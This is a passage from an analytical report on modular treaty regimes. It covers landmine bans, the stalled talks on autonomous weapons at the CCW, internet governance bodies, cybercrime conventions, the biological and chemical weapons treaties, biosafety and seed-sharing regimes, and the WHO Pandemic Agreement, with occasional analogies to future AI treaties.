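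The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their rules are stricter than the convention's, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. All three accept the convention's weaker 1996 protocol on mines, which requires armies to mark and record minefields and restricts mines that do not deactivate themselves.

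The landmine ban has had the larger effect. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. For years, even the large powers outside the treaty mostly avoided using landmines. In 2025 alone, clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). But at least 6,929 people were killed or injured that year, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the toll partly to new use and production. That total includes casualties from other explosive remnants of war, which the ban does not cover.

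### Leaving the landmine ban

The five European states that left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026 all border Russia. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes Finland's decision above all to a new assessment of Russian tactics, based on the war in Ukraine, along with political changes in Finland and the United States. Finland now plans to acquire one million mines, according to *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (Overton, 2026), written for a group that campaigns against such weapons.

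The modular design softened the effect of these exits. The five countries gave up one prohibition but are still bound by the weaker rules of the 1996 protocol on mines. The other 162 members have stayed.

Leaving a narrow treaty can still burden a country's allies. FOI expects particular trouble between Finland and Sweden, which plan to defend the region together although Sweden interprets the mine ban strictly. Swedish officers will have to work out what help they may lawfully give a Finnish unit that is laying mines.

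Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under the landmine treaty, a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the war is over. Ukraine therefore announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the text does not permit suspension. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when it matters most. The wartime clause did not prevent the breach, which fits Finke's argument that a state without a lawful way out is more likely to break the rules.

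### Autonomous weapons and the veto

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the 1980 convention since 2014. In October 2026 the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that they negotiate a protocol for 15 days in each of the next two years, so that it would be ready by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven other countries wanted a draft in 2027, and that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject at the end of October.

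The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

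Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text changed on the last night of negotiations. The majority first offered to replace the planned protocol with a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that meant, since the convention is already a framework with protocols. They then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, a draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both phrases were gone, and states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

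A group of government experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol. Jurist reports that campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks, and pointed out that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

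Russia and the United States could have let other states write a protocol on autonomous weapons and then declined to join it. This option to stay out is the usual attraction of a modular design, and it should make a veto unnecessary. But the landmine ban shows why a state may want to block a rule it would never have to accept. The ban made landmines disreputable, which made them more awkward to use even for states that had not joined. Such a protocol could have the same effect on armies investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and it would bind some of their allies.

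Separable protocols let each state decide for itself whether to join, but any state can still veto a protocol's adoption. Governments could change the adoption rule without bundling protocols into a package, for example by adopting them the way the ozone treaty's parties adopt amendments. Under the present practice, however, every state would have to consent to that change, and a state that expects to be outvoted will not readily give up its veto. Proposals for AI treaties modelled on arms control would also have to settle how protocols are adopted.

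The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urges governments to move the subject "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". This approach worked in 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus, and the General Assembly adopted it within a week by a large majority. Supporters of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons could probably conclude one in a few years if they accepted that Russia and the United States would stay out.

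Whether a treaty without the main producers would be worth writing depends on how far its norm would reach. An army can give up landmines more easily than a technology that its enemy uses to react faster, so states outside the treaty would probably feel less pressure to hold back than they did with landmines. Supporters may learn from the experts' work over the next two years how much a treaty with the main producers would have to leave out, and can then compare it with one they write alone.

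## Internet governance

Engineers wrote the internet's basic rules in the 1970s and 1980s, largely with American public money and before most governments took much interest. By the time diplomats began arguing about who should be in charge, private and non-profit bodies were already running the parts that every network has to share. Governments have since tried several times to bring internet governance under an intergovernmental organisation, without success.

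### Who runs what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers, writes many of the internet's technical standards. It avoids formal votes and decides by what its participants call "rough consensus and running code". Companies then choose which standards to build into their products. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates domain names and the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another, and five regional registries distribute the addresses. Governments can advise ICANN but have no vote there, whereas they are the only voters in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies and telephone networks.

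Treaties cover cybercrime. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, obliges its parties to outlaw acts such as hacking and computer fraud and to help one another collect electronic evidence. The UN General Assembly adopted a second convention on cybercrime in December 2024, but it has not yet taken effect. The limits on what governments may do to each other's networks come from the UN Charter, the laws of war and eleven voluntary norms.

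The political scientist Joseph Nye mapped these bodies and many others in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (2014). He placed the overall arrangement about halfway between a single legal structure and complete fragmentation.

### A network built in layers

These bodies need little coordination partly because of how the network works. Aguerre and Canabarro, in *Boundary work in Internet governance*, describe it as a set of layers that depend on one another but operate autonomously. In simplified form, cables and radio links carry the signals, and the internet protocol puts an address on each packet of data and sends it on. The next layer checks that the packets have arrived, and applications such as email use the data. Each layer needs to know what the one below it delivers, but not how it does so.

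If engineers had to connect 20 applications directly to 10 kinds of link, from copper wire to satellite, they would need 200 adaptations, one for each pairing. With the internet protocol as a common layer between them, they would need only 30, one for each application and each kind of link.

In 1981, Jerome Saltzer and two colleagues set out the end-to-end argument, which holds that the network should mostly just carry data and the computers at either end should do the rest. Someone who invents a new service can therefore launch it without anyone's permission. Internet governance institutions are largely divided along similar lines. For example, a government can reassign radio frequencies through the ITU without consulting the people who write email standards.

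The common layer cannot be modular, because every network has to use compatible addresses and the same root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .org. Otherwise, one name could lead to different places. The common layer is also slow to adapt. The original protocol allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for today's devices, and engineers published a successor in the 1990s. The two versions cannot communicate directly, so early adopters had to run both. Only about half of Google's users now reach it over the new version.

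Political disputes also cross layers. Cables and computers sit on some state's territory, so a government that cannot control what people write online can still pressure the companies that own the equipment.

### Geneva, Tunis and Dubai

Many governments resented that ICANN was partly accountable to the US Commerce Department. At the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, some wanted to hand ICANN's work to the ITU or a new UN body. The United States refused. The summit settled instead on the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners can discuss any issue but have no power to make decisions.

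The next attempt came through the ITU's 1988 regulations on international telephone traffic. Delegates from 151 states met in Dubai in December 2012 to update them, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. Nye writes that the underlying issue was how large a role the ITU would have in governing the internet. Authoritarian states and many developing countries wanted it to have a larger role, while Western governments feared that the ITU's cumbersome procedures would crowd out engineers and companies.

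In the end 89 countries signed and 55 did not (Khalil, 2012, *89 nations sign controversial UN telecom treaty*). The United States, Japan, India and most of Europe were among the 55. The conference had also passed resolutions on a common emergency number and on help for landlocked countries, which few governments would have opposed had they been considered separately. As at Reykjavik, disagreement over one subject kept the negotiators from agreeing on easier ones.

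The new regulations took effect on 1 January 2015, but the old ones still applied to the states that had not signed. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* describes this as two international frameworks side by side. The split has done little visible harm, since phone companies settle most international traffic through private contracts. It would have been far more dangerous if the treaty had governed the whole network.

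Members raised the subject again at the ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026. Some proposed changing how governments review the regulations, but the closing announcement did not resolve questions about the ITU's role in internet governance, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

The Forum has done better. It began with a temporary mandate, which governments renewed in 2010 and 2015, as CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* recounts. In its December 2025 review of the summits held twenty years earlier, the General Assembly made the Forum permanent by consensus. Its resolution also keeps companies, engineers and civil society in internet governance alongside governments.

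Developing countries complained during the talks that governments and firms in rich countries make the decisions that affect them. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports a late dispute over whether the Forum should have a section for governments. The compromise was a dialogue among governments in which everyone else can take part. The Forum's survival is weak evidence of its effect, because states have little reason to destroy a body that cannot decide anything.

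### Strong parts and weak ones

Nye compares seven parts of the cyber regime complex on four dimensions. Depth is whether the rules form a coherent whole, and breadth is how many states and other actors have accepted them. Fabric is tight where states are in control and loose where private actors dominate. Compliance is how widely people follow the rules.

| Issue | Compliance | Depth | Breadth | Fabric |
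|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names and standards | High | High | High | Loose |
| Crime | Mixed | High | Medium | Mixed |
| Privacy | Mixed | Medium | Low | Mixed |
| Human rights | Low | Medium | Medium | Loose |
| War and sabotage | Low | Medium | Low | Tight |
| Control of content | Low | Low | Low | Loose |
| Espionage | Low | Low | Low | Mixed |

The ratings are one scholar's judgement from 2014, and the text describes compliance on war as mixed while the table rates it low. But the gap between the first row and the others is too wide for these details to matter.

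Nye concludes that a special treaty on names and standards might make sense, but a treaty for all of cyberspace could be counterproductive. Loose links between issues let governments cooperate on crime while they disagree about espionage, and small groups of states can try out norms that others adopt later.

Suppose a shared technical standard is worth 12 to the country that designed it and 8 to another country, while incompatible standards are worth 2 to each. The second country may dislike the design and campaign for a different one, but it has no reason to break the shared standard, because it gets 8 by adopting it and 2 by refusing.

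Suppose a country gains 4 a year by spying on a rival's computers, and the rival loses 6. If neither country spies, each gets 0. If both spy, each loses 2, but each still does better by spying whatever the other does. The threat of mutual spying from then on could deter a country from spying first. Once caught, it would lose 2 a year, which is equivalent to losing 8 today if it values each year at 0.8 times the year before. Spying is still worthwhile if the chance of being identified in a given year is below one half, because the expected loss is then smaller than the gain of 4.

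Victims of hacking often cannot prove who did it. Nye notes that evidence in 2013 pointed clearly to the Chinese government in one major case, but in many others the culprit could as plausibly have been a private group as a state. An agreement on how AI systems exchange data would resemble the shared standard, while a promise not to use AI for cyberattacks would resemble the spying case.

The United States did get one agreement on espionage. In September 2015 President Obama and President Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions over the following year, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

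### Two conventions on cybercrime

Crime lies between these extremes, because most governments want hackers caught but disagree about what else counts as a crime. In the Budapest Convention negotiations, the United States could not accept a ban on racist material because its constitution protects free speech, so the negotiators put the ban in an optional protocol. The United States ratified the main convention in 2006 but never joined the protocol.

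Nye counted 42 parties to the Budapest Convention in 2014, and about 80 states belong today, though not China, Russia or India. Nye attributes the resistance to objections about sovereignty and the treaty's European origins, and to developing countries' doubts that the benefits would justify the cost of enforcement.

Russia then sought a rival treaty at the UN. It wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but the text governments adopted in 2024 deals mainly with hacking, fraud and the sharing of evidence, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Russia plans to ratify it with reservations.

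The UN Cybercrime Convention has so far made little progress toward taking effect. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, including Britain, Canada and Australia, but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. The United States has not signed. The Budapest Convention needed five ratifications and took effect less than three years after it opened for signature.

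Governments are already discussing what to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention. In 2026, Russia submitted a draft supplementary protocol that would cover terrorism, extremism, offences involving historical content and a catch-all category of harmful acts committed through computers. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spreading of false information with AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand first want proof that existing law leaves a gap (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). In January 2026, governments failed to agree on rules for the parties' future meetings, chiefly because they disputed how far non-governmental groups could take part. They will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating the protocol.

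A drawback of modular design here is that governments can use a protocol to reopen arguments they lost about the main treaty's scope, before anyone knows how the treaty works in practice. States that dislike the protocol can decline to join it, but they may still receive requests for evidence from governments that cite it.

### Norms for state conduct

The UN began convening groups of experts on state conduct in 2004. The experts agreed in 2013 that the laws of war apply online, and in 2015 they produced the eleven norms. Under one of them, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. The General Assembly endorsed the norms in December 2015. That month, hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, an attack the United States and Britain later blamed on Russian military intelligence.

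The next group broke up in 2017 without a report, and for a time the UN ran two parallel processes, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. Hofmann and Pawlak (2023), in *Governing cyberspace*, see this as part of a wider pattern in which governments first take a new subject to organisations of like-minded states and link it to whatever issues will win allies. The conflicting rules that result are hardest on poorer countries, which then ask a general body such as the UN to take over. But the move to the UN hardened the main division between states, and only piecemeal change is now possible there. Hofmann and Pawlak also criticise Johnson and Urpelainen for treating the connections between issues as given, when governments choose which ones to stress.

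In July 2025 governments agreed by consensus on a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in New York a year later. Old disagreements continued there. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), while other states think the existing norms are enough. Any state can block a decision. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that states also vetoed 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, without having to give reasons.

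The Mechanism's two working groups will meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. A conference every five years can change how the Mechanism works but cannot end it. EU Cyber Direct warns that this permanence has a drawback, because expiring mandates had forced earlier groups to agree on texts. Raustiala and Victor likewise attributed the agreements on plant genes to deadlines.

The UN process survived the failure of 2017, but evidence of its effect is much harder to find, because governments that accepted the norms have continued to attack one another's networks.

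### American backing

Separate bodies may have been able to run the internet's technical core because one powerful state backed it for most of its history. The US government held the contract under which ICANN managed the root zone, approved each change to the zone, and could have stepped in if the bodies had quarrelled.

In 2014 the United States announced that it would give up this role, on condition that no organisation of governments took its place. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. Engineers, address registries and domain name managers now have their own arrangements with ICANN, and each group could move its part of the work to another operator. No state has left the common root in the ten years since. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's top-level domain after the invasion, and ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral.

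American power also cannot explain why the other parts are so weak. The United States built the core, but it also wanted a lasting norm against stealing trade secrets and did not get one. Its own spying, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, undermined that effort, so it may not have been committed enough to the norm for the comparison to be fair.

Nye replies that regimes can outlast the dominance of the state that founded them, as those on trade and nuclear weapons did. The trade example is weaker now, because the United States later disabled the WTO's appeals body. It has also begun to leave some internet bodies. Its January 2026 list of 66 organisations to leave included the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that promotes human rights online. That exit did not affect domain names or technical standards, as one would expect in a modular system.

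But ICANN is still a California corporation, subject to American courts and sanctions. In 2019 Russia passed a law that provides for its own domain name system in case it is cut off. Raymond (2016) cautions in *Managing Decentralized Cyber Governance* that the cyber regime complex is not guaranteed to develop in ways that keep the internet stable. The core has not yet faced an American government that wanted to use it as leverage.

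## Biological weapons and biotechnology

Governments chose to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, after talks that had covered both, whereas they inherited the internet's division into separate bodies from the engineers who built it. The regimes since created for biotechnology contradict each other, and negotiators of a pandemic treaty postponed its hardest chapter so that they could adopt the rest.

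### Taking germs out of the talks

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans using chemical and biological weapons in war, but not owning them. After the Second World War, disarmament talks dealt with both kinds together and made no progress. In 1968 Britain proposed separating them and starting with biological weapons, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a short history of the biological treaty printed with its text, describes the argument that followed. The United States backed Britain in seeking a separate ban on biological weapons. Armies had used gas in modern wars, and many kept stocks to deter its use, so they would want reliable proof that their rivals had disarmed. Biological weapons raised fewer such difficulties. The Soviet Union wanted a single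 treaty and warned that a separate biological ban might intensify the chemical arms race.

President Nixon renounced biological warfare in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union and its allies gave up their demand for a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It forbids states from making or keeping germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

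Negotiators had removed chemical weapons from the biological treaty, but the bargain behind it was still partly tied to the dispute over chemicals. On the day Moscow changed its position, *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* told Henry Kissinger that the Soviets apparently assumed the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol. American politicians were still arguing about whether that protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, which US forces had used in Vietnam. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held back the biological treaty until that argument was resolved, and President Ford ratified both on the same day in January 1975.

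### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. A British minister told Parliament in July 1969 that no inspection in advance could guarantee that nobody was making such weapons (Hansard, 1969). But Britain wanted the UN Secretary-General to investigate automatically any state's complaint of a biological attack. The final text dropped this, and in November 1971 a member of Parliament asked the government to try to restore it (Hansard, 1971). Complaints go instead to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

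In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up an agency called Biopreparat to run a secret weapons programme. At its peak it employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*. By 1987 Biopreparat could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week, and President Yeltsin admitted in April 1992 that the programme existed (Issues in Science and Technology, *Bioweapons from Russia*).

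Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a hidden biological programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports their view that the campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Inspections might have corrected that belief.

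A joint treaty probably would not have stopped the Soviet programme. Moscow did not accept intrusive inspections of its missiles until 1987, so the realistic alternative in 1972 was probably no treaty at all. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports by Richard Guthrie, who has followed the treaty's meetings since 2006, gives the 1972 treaty a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. The size of its contribution is hard to judge because armies also had practical reasons to avoid weapons that could infect their own side.

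Even so, the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments, from running an offensive biological programme, and doubts remain about Russia's compliance. In its 2025 compliance report, the American government accused Russia of running an offensive programme that had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one, according to The Washington Times (2025). Russia denies having such a programme.

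### The chemical treaty and its lists

The biological treaty required its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. The negotiations lasted until the end of the Cold War, and in the meantime Iraq built a large chemical arsenal and used it against Iran. But the chemical treaty, which opened for signature in 1993, included the inspections that the biological treaty lacked.

| | Biological treaty | Chemical treaty |
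|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Parties | Nearly 190 | 193 |
| Inspections | None | Routine, and at short notice if a party requests one |
| Permanent staff | About four | About 500 |
| Stocks destroyed under inspection | None | More than 72,000 tonnes, the last in 2023 |
| Decisions | Consensus | Two thirds, if consensus fails |

Inspectors can check China's claims about its chemical weapons but not its claims about biological weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* reports that inspectors had visited China more than 500 times by 2024 to confirm that it had dismantled its former chemical programme. China also says it has never had a biological programme, which the United States disputes.

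Parties can update the chemical treaty by changing its lists, which determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors must check. The ban itself covers any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, listed or not. When a government proposes a change to the lists, the treaty's 41-member council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council supports the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change binds every party 180 days later. An uncontested change can therefore take effect in about a year. If a party objects, all the parties decide at their next conference.

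The parties first added chemicals to the lists in 2019. In March 2018 attackers in England had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of these chemicals. Russia, which denied any part in the attack, responded with its own proposal. The parties adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal.

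The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals did not include Novichok nerve agents until June 2020, although a Russian chemist had revealed their existence in 1992. Governments had preferred not to draw attention to the formulas. In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a Novichok that was not on the new lists. The attack was still illegal because the treaty also has a general ban on chemical weapons, so the slow update did not create a loophole.

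Toxins made by living things fall under both the biological and chemical weapons treaties, and that overlap has proved useful. In February 2026, European governments announced that Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been given epibatidine, a poison found in dart frogs. Giordano notes in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* that governments have treated the case as a breach of the chemical treaty, although the poison is also a biological toxin. Unlike the biological treaty, the chemical treaty has inspectors. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, called for inspections of suspected Russian sites and for suspending Russia's voting rights if it refused them.

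### Rejecting the protocol in 2001

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits, partly modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. After six and a half years they had a 218-page draft. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support it, even with changes.

*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (USINFO, 2001) explains why the United States opposed the protocol. A few recognisable factories make the ingredients of chemical weapons, so inspectors can list them and visit them regularly. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. The protocol would have covered only a fraction of them, and inspectors would have visited only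 a sample of those. Mahley also feared that visits would expose trade secrets and American biodefence research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, of which it must declare 500, and inspectors visit 50 of those a year. A secret laboratory placed at random has a 0.5 per cent chance of a visit each year and about 5 per cent over a decade. A government can lower the chance further by hiding its laboratory among the undeclared sites. Supporters of the protocol replied that, besides routine visits, a party could have demanded an investigation of a suspicious site, and a government planning to cheat could never have been sure of escaping one. Two weeks before the rejection, a former American ambassador, James Leonard, had argued at a congressional hearing that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws. At the same hearing, Mahley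 (2001) put the administration's case in *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

Mahley's argument depends on how many sites could do the forbidden work. Training the most advanced AI systems requires large data centres, which in this respect are more like chemical factories than biology laboratories. After training, people can run a system in many more places, so checking how they use it would be more like inspecting biology laboratories.

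Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at that session that did not support the protocol. The others could have finished it alone, as supporters of the landmine ban had done four years earlier, but most were unwilling to continue. Without the United States, which had the largest declared biodefence programme, the protocol would have missed much of what it was meant to cover. The delegates could not agree on a report of the session because they disagreed about whether to blame the United States.

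The biological treaty also contains a small bargain. Article X promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, though *BWC Article X* (2025) explains that each state decides for itself what this requires. Limiting the treaty to one kind of weapon did not keep trade disputes out of the protocol talks. Some governments demanded that members stop coordinating their export controls outside the treaty, and Mahley answered that the agreement was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty".

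### Talks with five days left

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and extended its work into 2026 (Guthrie 2025). At the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft text and had five negotiating days left.

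Negotiators worked on the draft as a package. CBW Events explains that agreement on each paragraph holds only if the members agree on the whole document. The draft would create one body to review scientific advances and another to help members cooperate on peaceful uses of biology. Richer countries mostly want the first body and developing countries the second, so negotiators kept the two texts parallel.

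The subjects that divided governments in 2001 remain unresolved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) highlights controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, where importers want easier access and exporters want to keep the right to refuse. Delegates also disagreed about sanctions and about whether any future verification should be legally binding. Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions, and the United States raised objections in August, including to accepting money from non-party donors such as the European Union.

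Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, said that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". According to CBW Events, some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice, partly because it has no equivalent of Article X. Governments could then set up scientific advice and investigations of alleged attacks without also having to agree on a cooperation body, which would be forum shopping to break up a package.

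The working group's final session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned delegates in a message that advances in AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop, and that the treaty still had no means of verification and no permanent scientific body (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The group reports to a conference in 2027. Its chairman fears that the decisions will have to wait for the next conference, in 2032, unless the 2027 one can put them into effect at once.

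The lack of inspections also leaves accusations unresolved. In May 2026 Russia accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, argues that without verification the treaty is becoming an arena for political accusations. Russia has made many of these accusations, but the argument also applies to those made against it.

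In 1972 members postponed two difficult subjects, chemical weapons and inspections for biological weapons, and only the first ever reached a treaty. When governments resumed serious work on chemical weapons, the main possessors still had large stocks to give up, and each wanted proof that the other had done so. With biological weapons, every party had already promised to have none. A government that disliked inspections already had its rivals' promises and gained little more by agreeing to be inspected.

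### Precaution against trade law

The treaties on weapons leave gaps, while those that apply to genetically modified crops overlap and conflict. The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000 under the UN's biodiversity convention, lets a country decide whether to admit living modified organisms, such as seeds, before their first import for planting. Under Article 10, the country may refuse the organisms even if their risks are scientifically uncertain. The World Trade Organization's agreement on health measures requires members to support restrictions with a risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, they may act provisionally, but they must look for more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

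The drafters knew that the protocol could clash with existing agreements. One sentence in its preamble states that it does not change rights and duties under those agreements, and the next states that this is not meant to subordinate the protocol to them. Exporting countries could cite the first sentence and importing countries the second. This is a clear example of what Raustiala and Victor predicted, that negotiators would put off conflicts where regimes meet.

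The European Union stopped approving new modified crops in 1998. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case at the WTO in 2003, and the judges ruled in 2006 that Europe had caused undue delay and that several European governments had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. Europe had asked the judges to take the Cartagena Protocol into account, but they declined because none of the three complainants was a party to it.

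Europe had resumed approvals by then, but the ruling changed little on European farms. In 2015 the EU let its members ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory. Only one modified crop, a type of maize, has been grown commercially in the EU in recent years, mostly in Spain.

Johnson and Urpelainen's theory predicts that states will integrate regimes that harm each other, but trade and biosafety have stayed apart. The theory assumes that states care about both aims and belong to both regimes. Here the largest exporters wanted open markets and stayed out of the protocol, while Europe belonged to both. The protocol now guides importers' biosafety laws and the WTO polices how they apply them, as described earlier. The protocol has about 170 parties and has helped many poorer countries write such laws. It still does badly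 on the test of conclusion, because the United States, Canada and Argentina, which grow a large share of the world's modified crops, remain outside it.

### Who owns a seed

Plant breeders need genes from many places, and until the 1980s governments generally treated seeds and plant genes as a common heritage that anyone could collect. Companies in rich countries then won patents and breeders' rights over improved varieties, and developing countries complained that they had to pay for products developed from seeds taken from their fields for free.

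Governments took different parts of this dispute to different forums, and each forum strengthened someone's claim to own genetic resources that had been free. Raustiala and Victor drew on this history for their theory. At the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), where developing countries had a majority, members recognised "farmers' rights" in 1989, in return for generations of work improving crops. The 1992 biodiversity convention gave each state sovereignty over its genetic resources and let it set terms for access. The 1994 trade rules obliged WTO members to protect new plant varieties through patents or an effective system of their own.

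The biodiversity convention did not cover collections that existed before it took effect, including those of the international gene banks, which held hundreds of thousands of samples of wheat, rice, maize and other crops. The conference that finished the convention's text left the status of those collections and the issue of farmers' rights for the FAO to resolve.

The FAO's members adopted a separate treaty on plant genetic resources in November 2001, and it has been in force since 2004. It creates a common pool of 35 food crops and 29 kinds of forage plant. Anyone who wants a sample for research or breeding signs the same standard contract. A wheat variety might have ancestors from twenty countries, and without the pool a breeder could have to negotiate with each of them. If a company sells a new variety containing material from the pool and does not let others use it freely for breeding,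 it must pay 0.77 per cent of the variety's sales into a fund for farmers in developing countries.

The negotiators agreed on rules for access but left much of the rest vague. Governments may decide how to implement farmers' rights. Recipients may not claim property rights that limit access to the material "in the form received", but countries still disagree about whether a company can patent a gene it has isolated from a sample.

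The treaty has been far better at providing access than at collecting payments. Its system has moved millions of samples, and the United States, after long hesitation, joined in 2017. But the first compulsory payment, about $119,000, came only in 2018. Breeding a variety takes years, and companies can often avoid having to pay by using other sources or letting other breeders use their varieties. The treaty has also adapted poorly. Its list of crops omits soya and groundnuts, and talks on extending the list began in 2013, broke down in 2019 and later resumed.

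Technology has opened another gap because the standard contract applies to seeds, and a company can now download a plant's genetic sequence without asking for the seed. Members of the biodiversity convention tried to close a similar gap with a fund, launched in February 2025, that takes voluntary payments from companies that profit from sequence data. Negotiators of the pandemic treaty face the same problem with viruses.

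### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu with the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2007, after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia did not expect to be able to afford. In 2011 governments agreed on an arrangement limited to influenza with pandemic potential. Companies that use the WHO's laboratory network help to pay for it and promise a share of their vaccines in a pandemic.

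During the Covid-19 pandemic no such arrangement covered coronaviruses, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. Governments began negotiating a broader treaty in 2022. Under its central exchange, companies would get quick access to dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and poorer countries would get a share of the resulting products. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their current production available to the WHO and donate at least half of that.

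Negotiators could not settle how pathogen access and benefit sharing would work, so they moved the details to an annex. The World Health Assembly adopted the rest of the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. The Assembly set up a working group to finish the annex for May 2026 (WHO, 2026).

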